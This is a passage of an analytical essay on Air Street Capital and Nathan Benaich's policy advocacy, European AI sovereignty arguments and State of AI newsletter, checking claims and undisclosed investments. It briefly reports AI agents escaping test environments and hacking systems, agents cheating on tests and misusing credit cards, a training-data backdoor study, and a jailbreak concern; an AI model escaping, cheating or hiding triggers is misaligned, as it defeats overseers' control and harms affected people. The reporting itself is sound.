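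Finally, Air Street wanted the government to reverse its decision to cancel a national supercomputer, and to open public computing power to young companies through a short application. The submission contains almost nothing about regulating AI. Air Street called building regulators' capacity crucial, but left that subject to others. The only regulations it asked the government to relax were those on venture funds.

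Nearly all of this would help firms like Air Street. Smaller university stakes leave more for founders and investors, public contracts would help the defence startups it backs, and Benaich is a solo general partner. The submission also suggested that an outside company such as CoreWeave or Crusoe might run the public computing cluster. Benaich had a personal stake in Crusoe by the end of 2025. The submission doesn't mention one, though he may have invested after it was written. But Air Street also argued that managers with a record of one or two funds should no longer need state support, which would probably have excluded Air Street because it had already raised its second fund.

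Clifford's plan, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), matched Air Street's submission most closely on procurement. It recommended buying in stages and compensating startups "for the rounds they make it through". It also called for at least 20 times more public computing power for AI research by 2030. But it recommended a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, that would invest directly in companies, which Air Street had advised against. It didn't address university stakes or small funds. Other people were also advising Clifford, so even the match on procurement doesn't prove that the idea came from Air Street.

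A year later, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), the UK government's progress review, counted 38 of the 50 actions as met. The government had committed £2 billion to expanding computing power and £750 million to the next national supercomputer, in Edinburgh. It had introduced faster tenders for AI products, although the review does not mention paying startups for each round. The Sovereign AI unit had up to £500 million to spend, and its chair was a venture capitalist from Balderton Capital.

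### The EU AI Act and "political branding"

Air Street criticized the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, more harshly. In mid-2025 it published an essay by Max Cutler, an independent writer, edited by Benaich. Cutler mainly argued that the rules would be obsolete by the time they fully applied. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, almost two years before GPT-4 came out, and some public authorities would not have to comply fully until August 2030. Cutler also quoted a Berlin consultant who said that about 60% of the AI prototypes his agency had built for medium-sized German firms never left the lab, because clients were unsure what the Act required.

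The age of the Act matters less than Cutler suggests because, as the essay explains, the Act mostly sorts AI systems by use, such as social scoring or healthcare, and those categories don't go out of date with each new model. The consultant's complaint is also an argument for clearer guidance. A commentary in Fortune (2025) made that case, arguing that startups suffered from bureaucracy across the single market and that removing AI safeguards would not help them. Cutler's other main example, six-month waits for European supercomputers, drew a reply from a doctoral student who had received 200,000 hours of computing time within two weeks.

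Cutler's argument about the timetable was better supported. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026). Benaich had forecast in 2024 that the EU would soften the Act.

Sovereign AI is the idea that a country should control its own AI capacity. In *'Sovereign AI' is political branding*, published in June 2025, Benaich (2025) argued that owning a model is mostly symbolic because rivals surpass any model within months. He pointed to the United Arab Emirates, which was spending $20 billion on a "sovereign" project that relied on American chips and software. France had celebrated Mistral, its national AI lab, but more efficient Chinese models then overtook it. He said countries should invest in things that last, such as expert data, security, open-source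 tools and "good enough" alternatives to NVIDIA's chips.

### The order of June 2026

A year later, the US government showed the risk of such dependence when it ordered Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer to be sure of complying. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other companies' models could do the same things without a jailbreak. It added that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

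This was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

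Benaich responded in *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* while the models were still offline. He argued that European hospitals, banks and defence ministries increasingly run on American models, which the US government can switch off, and that the open alternatives are either Chinese or behind the frontier. He expected the gap to widen as AI starts to improve itself and becomes an input to every other industry, and countries without a frontier model to lose control of their economies. In his view, Europe can't match American infrastructure spending, which he put at $450 billion a year, but it doesn't have to. It needs a model of its own that is good enough to make a cut-off "survivable rather than catastrophic", because a country with a fallback can bargain over access.

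The order is weaker evidence than he suggests. Fable was four days old, so few hospitals could have depended on it yet. Anthropic's older models stayed available everywhere, which he doesn't mention, and American customers lost Fable too. But the order does set a precedent, and the next one might cover more models or last longer.

If self-improving AI widens the gap every month, as Benaich argues, a "good enough" European model also becomes less adequate every month, and less useful in a negotiation. He doesn't estimate how far behind a fallback could be, or what it would cost. Chinese open-weight models are already a cheaper fallback, and nobody can switch them off once a company has downloaded them. Benaich dismisses them as a "thornier" dependency, which is reasonable for a defence ministry but less obviously so for a bank that needs a fallback for three weeks.

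In both sovereignty pieces, Benaich wants Europe to have alternatives it can fall back on, but he changed his mind about models without acknowledging it. In 2025 he cited Chinese labs overtaking Mistral as evidence that a national model was an illusion. By his 2026 standard, Mistral's rank hardly matters as long as its models keep essential services running. He doesn't make the point that best reconciles the two pieces, which is that imported chips keep working after an export ban, while a rented model stops at once. A European lab with its own model and data centre could therefore survive on American hardware for years. Air Street owns shares in Black Forest Labs and Poolside, so it would gain if Europe bought more from its own labs. Benaich mentions in the essay that he is an investor, but not those holdings.

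### Can Europe regulate an industry it doesn't have?

Benaich dismissed the reply that regulation is also a form of power, writing that "You cannot regulate, or be cut off from, an industry you do not have." This contradicts the rest of his essay, which is about Europe being cut off from such an industry. He is also legally wrong that Europe cannot regulate one. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%..." (August 2026). On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents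 had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

Air Street had itself given a counterexample in its California essay, observing that Big Tech would have killed the EU's data protection law if it could, and that penalties under it had run into billions.

Benaich could still make the weaker claim that Europe can't regulate very hard. The Commission's strongest threat is to keep a model out of Europe, which would leave European customers in the same position as the American order did. The threat works only if the lab needs Europe's market more than Europe needs the model, so a credible European alternative would strengthen it. The new powers are also untested. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts the escaped agents outside the Commission's powers, according to The Next Web's "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (October 2026).

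Other critics think the focus should be on cloud infrastructure rather than models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run about 65 to 70% of Europe's cloud infrastructure, according to figures cited by the Oxford Internet Institute. Writers in Tech Policy Press argue that Europe's attempts to build its own AI risk deepening its dependence on these companies. Their example is DeepL, a German translation company that had made sovereignty a selling point and used only its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would start using Amazon's cloud too. Benaich partly agrees with these critics, since he tells companies to hold "models and compute" of their own where it matters, but his essay barely discusses the cloud.

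*AI and the European Union's Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026), from ICLE, a think tank with some corporate funding, argues against sovereignty rules. It points out that AI labs and cloud companies have already reserved much of the available computing power in multi-year deals. European customers have to take the prices they are offered, and a rule that kept American clouds out would leave them with even less choice. This is a good argument against the strictest proposals, but Benaich didn't ask for such rules. An analysis in Lawfare gives him some support against people who want Europe to concentrate on adopting foreign AI. It found that strategy economically rational, but warned that it left Europe with no fallback in a crisis.

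### How sceptical of regulation?

All these texts can be described as "pro-innovation", but the term is not very informative because their opponents also claim to support innovation. Wiener promised that SB 1047 would leave startups free to innovate, and Clifford told ministers in his plan to be "on the side of innovators".

The essays on SB 1047 and the EU AI Act are sceptical of regulation, but even they make large concessions. Air Street accepted in 2024 that some AI safety law was inevitable and that governments often regulate technologies directly. Cutler wanted a central European authority that could act quickly, which would be a stronger regulator than the one he was criticising. In 2026 Benaich said Europe's instinct to govern AI was "right". He cited the British financial regulator's sandbox, where startups test products on real customers under supervision, as a model.

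In these texts, Air Street supports some public spending and accepts some compulsory rules. It wanted public money for a supercomputer and for new venture funds, and Benaich complained that Europe's spending on AI was a "rounding error" beside America's. In the British submission, the firm wanted lighter rules for venture funds but strict ones for universities, backed by financial penalties.

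## The newsletter since 2025: contents, disclosures and readers

Issues of the State of AI newsletter follow roughly the same order: notices from the firm, commentary on the news, summaries of research papers, and deals. Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026), the February issue, has five notices, four pieces of commentary, six paper summaries, 33 funding rounds and 14 exits (sales, mergers and stock market listings). Deals make up 47 of its 62 items, though most are only a sentence long. All five notices promote Benaich's own activities or investments: meet-ups, an annual conference, recent essays, the reader survey, and jobs at companies he has backed.

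### The February 2026 issue

The commentary opens with a sell-off in software shares, which had lost nearly $285 billion of market value in two weeks. Benaich traces it to Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works with the files and programs on a user's computer, and to the legal, finance and marketing plugins that followed. Investors had paid high prices for software companies because customers renewed their subscriptions year after year. If businesses can rebuild their legal or finance work around agents at a fraction of the cost, fewer will renew.

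Share prices had fallen while the companies' results were still strong, so Benaich inferred that investors were worried about the distant future. He left open whether they had overreacted, and said the next results would show whether customers were leaving. The analysis is useful, and he mentioned that Air Street had been investing on the same theory.

The second piece covers the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which bars use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. In a January memo, the Pentagon asserted that military necessity overrides a supplier's usage policy. Benaich chose this story well. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case" (October 2026).

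Benaich next covers Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted 1.7 million agent accounts. He reports both the excitement over agents that appeared to debate philosophy and start religions, and MIT Technology Review's revelation that humans had produced much of the viral content. He is more worried about OpenClaw, the free personal agent behind much of Moltbook's activity. Cisco analysed 31,000 add-on skills for such agents and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them.

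The last piece is about a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that AI chips need. Two of its makers, SK Hynix and Micron, had sold out through 2026, and prices had doubled. Benaich warns startups that "you cannot rent HBM from a cloud provider" as they can AI chips. That is wrong in practice, because the memory is packaged with the chip and is rented along with it. The shortage threatens startups that build hardware, while those that rent computing power would mainly face higher prices.

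The balance between research and deals changes from issue to issue:

| | November 2025 | February 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notices | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Pieces of commentary | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Paper summaries | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| Funding | 26 rounds, listed | 33 rounds, listed | 9 companies, in prose |
| Exits | 5 | 14 | 5 listed, 2 more in prose |

Air Street Press' *State of AI* (2026) for May also added a six-point summary and five questions to watch. Its section on deals lists fewer items and gives more explanation, which suits most readers better. It uses "exit" loosely, though, since its five exits include SpaceX's option to buy the coding company Cursor and an acquisition that China blocked.

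### Is it still monthly?

The archive of Benaich's older mailing list shows seven issues between April and December 2025. None appeared between 3 August and 9 November, a 14-week gap during which he published the annual report. The "December" issue went out on 30 November.

Air Street Press also publishes audio editions. One on its podcast feed, dated 12 April 2026, covers the whole first quarter, including the Pentagon dispute and the merger of xAI into SpaceX, both of which the February issue had already covered. The 4 May edition covers a single month again. In October, Benaich (2026) still invited readers of *The State of AI Report 2026* to subscribe to "my monthly State of AI newsletter". Anyone who relies on it for news can expect occasional gaps of two or three months.

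### A paper and a rumour

One of the February summaries covers *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which reports a trial in which 52 programmers learned to use Trio, an unfamiliar Python library (a package of ready-made code). Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. Everyone had 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Benaich correctly reports the main results, which were that the AI users were not significantly faster and did worse on the quiz.

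He got some of the details wrong. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but he wrote that it was Anthropic's Claude, an easy mistake because the study came from Anthropic. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it, but he wrote that the two groups performed similarly on the tasks.

Benaich repeated the finding that AI users scored "17% lower". Anthropic's blog post about the trial gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without, which is a gap of 17 percentage points but a relative drop of about 25%. The researchers introduced this confusion, and their own numbers don't quite match either. They report a difference of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, or about 15 percentage points.

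Benaich's conclusion that AI may trade "short-term productivity" for "long-term expertise" goes beyond the evidence. The trial found no significant gain in productivity and could not measure long-term expertise, because the quiz came straight after the tasks.

He was more careful about the programmers who asked the assistant for explanations, saying they learned "nearly as well" as those without AI. The 12 people in the three most engaged groups averaged about 69%, slightly above the group without AI. But they chose how to use the assistant, so they may already have been keener or better programmers.

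A summary of MALT in the November 2025 issue has a more technical mistake. MALT is a collection of AI agents' transcripts from the safety organisation METR, and it includes examples of agents cheating on tests. Benaich wrote that automatic monitors detected one kind of cheating with an "area-under-ROC" score of 0.96 at a 5% false-alarm rate. That score measures a detector's performance across all false-alarm rates, so it can't apply to a single rate. The summary probably combines two separate results.

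The rumour was about DeepSeek V4, a coding model that Benaich told readers in February to expect in the middle of that month. He said it would have one trillion parameters, be able to run on two consumer graphics cards and handle at least a million tokens of text at once, and that DeepSeek would "almost certainly" release it openly.

DeepSeek (2026) released a preview on 24 April, about ten weeks late by that timetable, and reminded readers to rely only on its official accounts for news about the company. As rumoured, the weights were open and the limit was a million tokens. But the larger version had 1.6 trillion parameters and the smaller one 284 billion. Even at half a byte per parameter, the smaller version would need about 142 gigabytes, more than the combined 48 gigabytes on the two cards Benaich named.

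Benaich did hedge, writing that V4 was "expected" and ending with an unfinished sentence that began with "if". The May issue covered the real release without mentioning that he had got the date, size and hardware wrong.

### The bubble and the billion euros

Benaich began his commentary in Air Street Press' November 2025 issue by complaining that the media "is drumming up the AI bubble narrative (again)". He replied that research was producing repeatable breakthroughs, businesses were adopting AI, and the big AI and cloud companies already had huge revenues. Even if they built too much, he argued, the result would mostly be lower costs and lasting assets such as chip factories and power plants.

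That last argument doesn't address the financial losses, which are what most people fear from a bubble. A power plant can be useful for decades after the people who financed it have lost their money. One of the two essays he recommended in support was even called "The benefits of bubbles".

Further down, the same issue reports that the Bank of England had compared AI valuations to the dotcom bubble, and that Jerome Powell, chair of the Federal Reserve, disagreed. It also mentions $48 billion of bonds from Oracle and Meta. This gives readers evidence on both sides, but only after Benaich's opening has treated worry about a bubble as a media habit. The Bank was still worried a year later, when it warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system, according to Reuters' "Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges" (November 2026).

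Benaich continued the theme in the December 2025 issue of Air Street Press' *State of AI*, recommending the annual report as a way to "temper your friend's AI bubble banter". Three months later, he announced his $232 million fund. Even if he is sincere, someone raising money to buy AI companies has an interest in investors not thinking those companies are overpriced.

The November issue is also scathing about Apply AI, the European Commission's €1 billion plan to get industries such as healthcare and manufacturing to use AI. Benaich called the sum "negligible" beside the hundreds of billions going into AI in America and Asia. He wrote "Sounds good, show us the goods!" about the EU's wider promises, and said Apply AI risked being symbolic without far more capital and faster regulatory reform.

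He may be right that €1 billion is too little, but he was comparing a public programme to encourage adoption with data-centre budgets that are largely private. The US government's partnership with the chipmaker AMD to build two supercomputers, which he described in his previous paragraph, is a closer comparison. It also had a budget of about $1 billion, part of it private, and he took it as a sign of how seriously America treats computing power.

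Benaich was gentler with Poolside too. The issue describes at length the company's plan for a 2-gigawatt computing campus in Texas, and repeats its founders' view that an AI company without its own infrastructure is "cosplaying". Benaich didn't ask how Poolside would pay for the campus, though it was then as much a promise as Apply AI.

The defence coverage has a similar tilt. Benaich welcomed Germany's plan to order up to €900 million of strike drones as a signal that European procurement was "finally moving faster with real money attached". Air Street owns a stake in Delian Alliance Industries, which makes surveillance and strike systems in Europe, but he doesn't mention the stake there.

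The research summaries are much less flattering to the industry. Four of the 16 in November are about models' weaknesses or the difficulty of testing them:

- Researchers planted a hidden trigger in models of very different sizes with just 250 malicious documents in the training data.
- A study of 21,730 agent runs found that more reasoning effort often went with lower accuracy. Some agents looked up a test's answers online or misused credit cards.
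- MALT contains 103 cases in which agents cheated without any prompting to do so.
- Anthropic tested whether its models could notice a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal activity. The best method worked about 20% of the time.

An investor who only wanted to promote AI would have left these out, but they had little effect on the commentary. If agents cheat on tests, some of the progress that test scores show may not be real. That matters to Benaich's case against a bubble, but he didn't connect the two.

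By May, Benaich was writing that current benchmarks overstate what models can do. He cited a test in which agents managed a betting budget over a football season and every leading model lost money on average. He also summarised a study of 25,000 runs by "AI scientist" systems, in which the systems ignored evidence in 68% of cases.

Benaich was more excitable in the May piece on hacking. Two models had completed a full break-in of a simulated company network, one in three of ten attempts and the other in two. He noted that nobody was defending the network, but still announced an "existential crisis" for older security companies. That claim went further than his evidence, though later results have moved in its direction. The UK AI Security Institute's "GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date" (December 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra compromised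 a hardened network in every completed run, again without active defenders.

### Which stakes does Benaich disclose?

The three issues cover or promote at least seven companies in which Benaich has a stake, apart from short items of portfolio news:

| Issue | Company | Where it appears | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Poolside | Commentary on data centres | "Air Street portfolio company" |
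| November 2025 | Wayve | Paper summary | None |
| November 2025 | Crusoe | List of funding rounds | None |
| February 2026 | ElevenLabs | List of funding rounds | None |
| February 2026 | Synthesia | List of funding rounds | In the notices only |
| May 2026 | General Reasoning | Commentary on the betting test, which it created | "an Air Street portfolio company" |
| May 2026 | Odyssey | Speakers at Benaich's conference | None |

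Benaich almost certainly held the undisclosed stakes at the time. ElevenLabs and Synthesia appear in the firm's review of 2025, which the February issue advertised. Wayve was in the review of 2022, and in October 2026 he named Wayve and Odyssey among his investments. The evidence for Crusoe is slightly weaker because the review of 2025 shows what he owned about seven weeks after the November issue.

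Benaich tends to label the companies his funds own but not his personal and older stakes. Odyssey is an exception, since a fund owns it but he doesn't label it. The distinction may make sense inside the firm, but readers can't guess it.

Most of the omissions do little harm, because the size of a funding round doesn't depend on who reports it. But the entry on ElevenLabs calls it "the leading AI audio company" and adds that its revenue had passed $330 million. None of the other 32 entries calls a company the leader in its field or gives its revenue. The Wayve summary also ends with praise, calling the paper's approach "one of the founding ideas at Wayve". However, Benaich wrote just as warmly in February about a driving simulator from Waymo, one of Wayve's main rivals.

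The podcast feed describes the publisher as "an AI-native investor" and advertises "portfolio news", so readers should be able to tell that an investor publishes Air Street Press. But none of the three issues has a general statement that Benaich may own shares in the companies he writes about. One such statement at the bottom of an issue, with a link to a full list of holdings, would cover every case in the table.

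### Who reads it?

The newsletter reportedly had over 25,000 subscribers in March 2024, a figure that probably came from Benaich because outsiders can't see a mailing list. Air Street itself counted over half a million views in 2025, or about 42,000 a month. That is respectable for a specialist publication, but one person can account for many views.

The newsletter gets few public reactions. On the older mailing list, the seven issues from April to December 2025 received between 8 and 15 likes each, and the announcement of the 2025 report received 39. The announcement of the 2026 report received 23 on Air Street Press. These counts are a poor guide to the number of readers, because people who read a newsletter in their inbox seldom click "like" and the readership is split between two lists. Judging by the counts, though, few readers seem to treat the newsletter as a place for discussion.

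The reader survey gives another rough measure. It had over 600 responses in early September 2025 and over 1,200 by the time of the October report. The December and February issues both gave the total as over 1,400, in identical sentences, so either few new responses had come in or Air Street Press had not updated the number.

The subscriber, view and reaction counts don't separate investors from researchers, founders or officials. The speakers for the June 2026 conference included two senior people from Google DeepMind, so some researchers may take Benaich seriously, but this doesn't prove that they read his newsletter.

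Benaich would need readership figures for rival reports as well as his own to support the claim that the annual report is the most widely read of its kind. The report has still drawn coverage from The Batch, the blogger Lee and a Korean developer forum.

The Batch and Lee judged Benaich's own forecasts in the report, while the Korean forum mostly passed on findings he had collected from others, such as the test scores from Artificial Analysis. Citations of that kind are evidence that people find his selection convenient, but the reliability of the numbers still depends on the original source.
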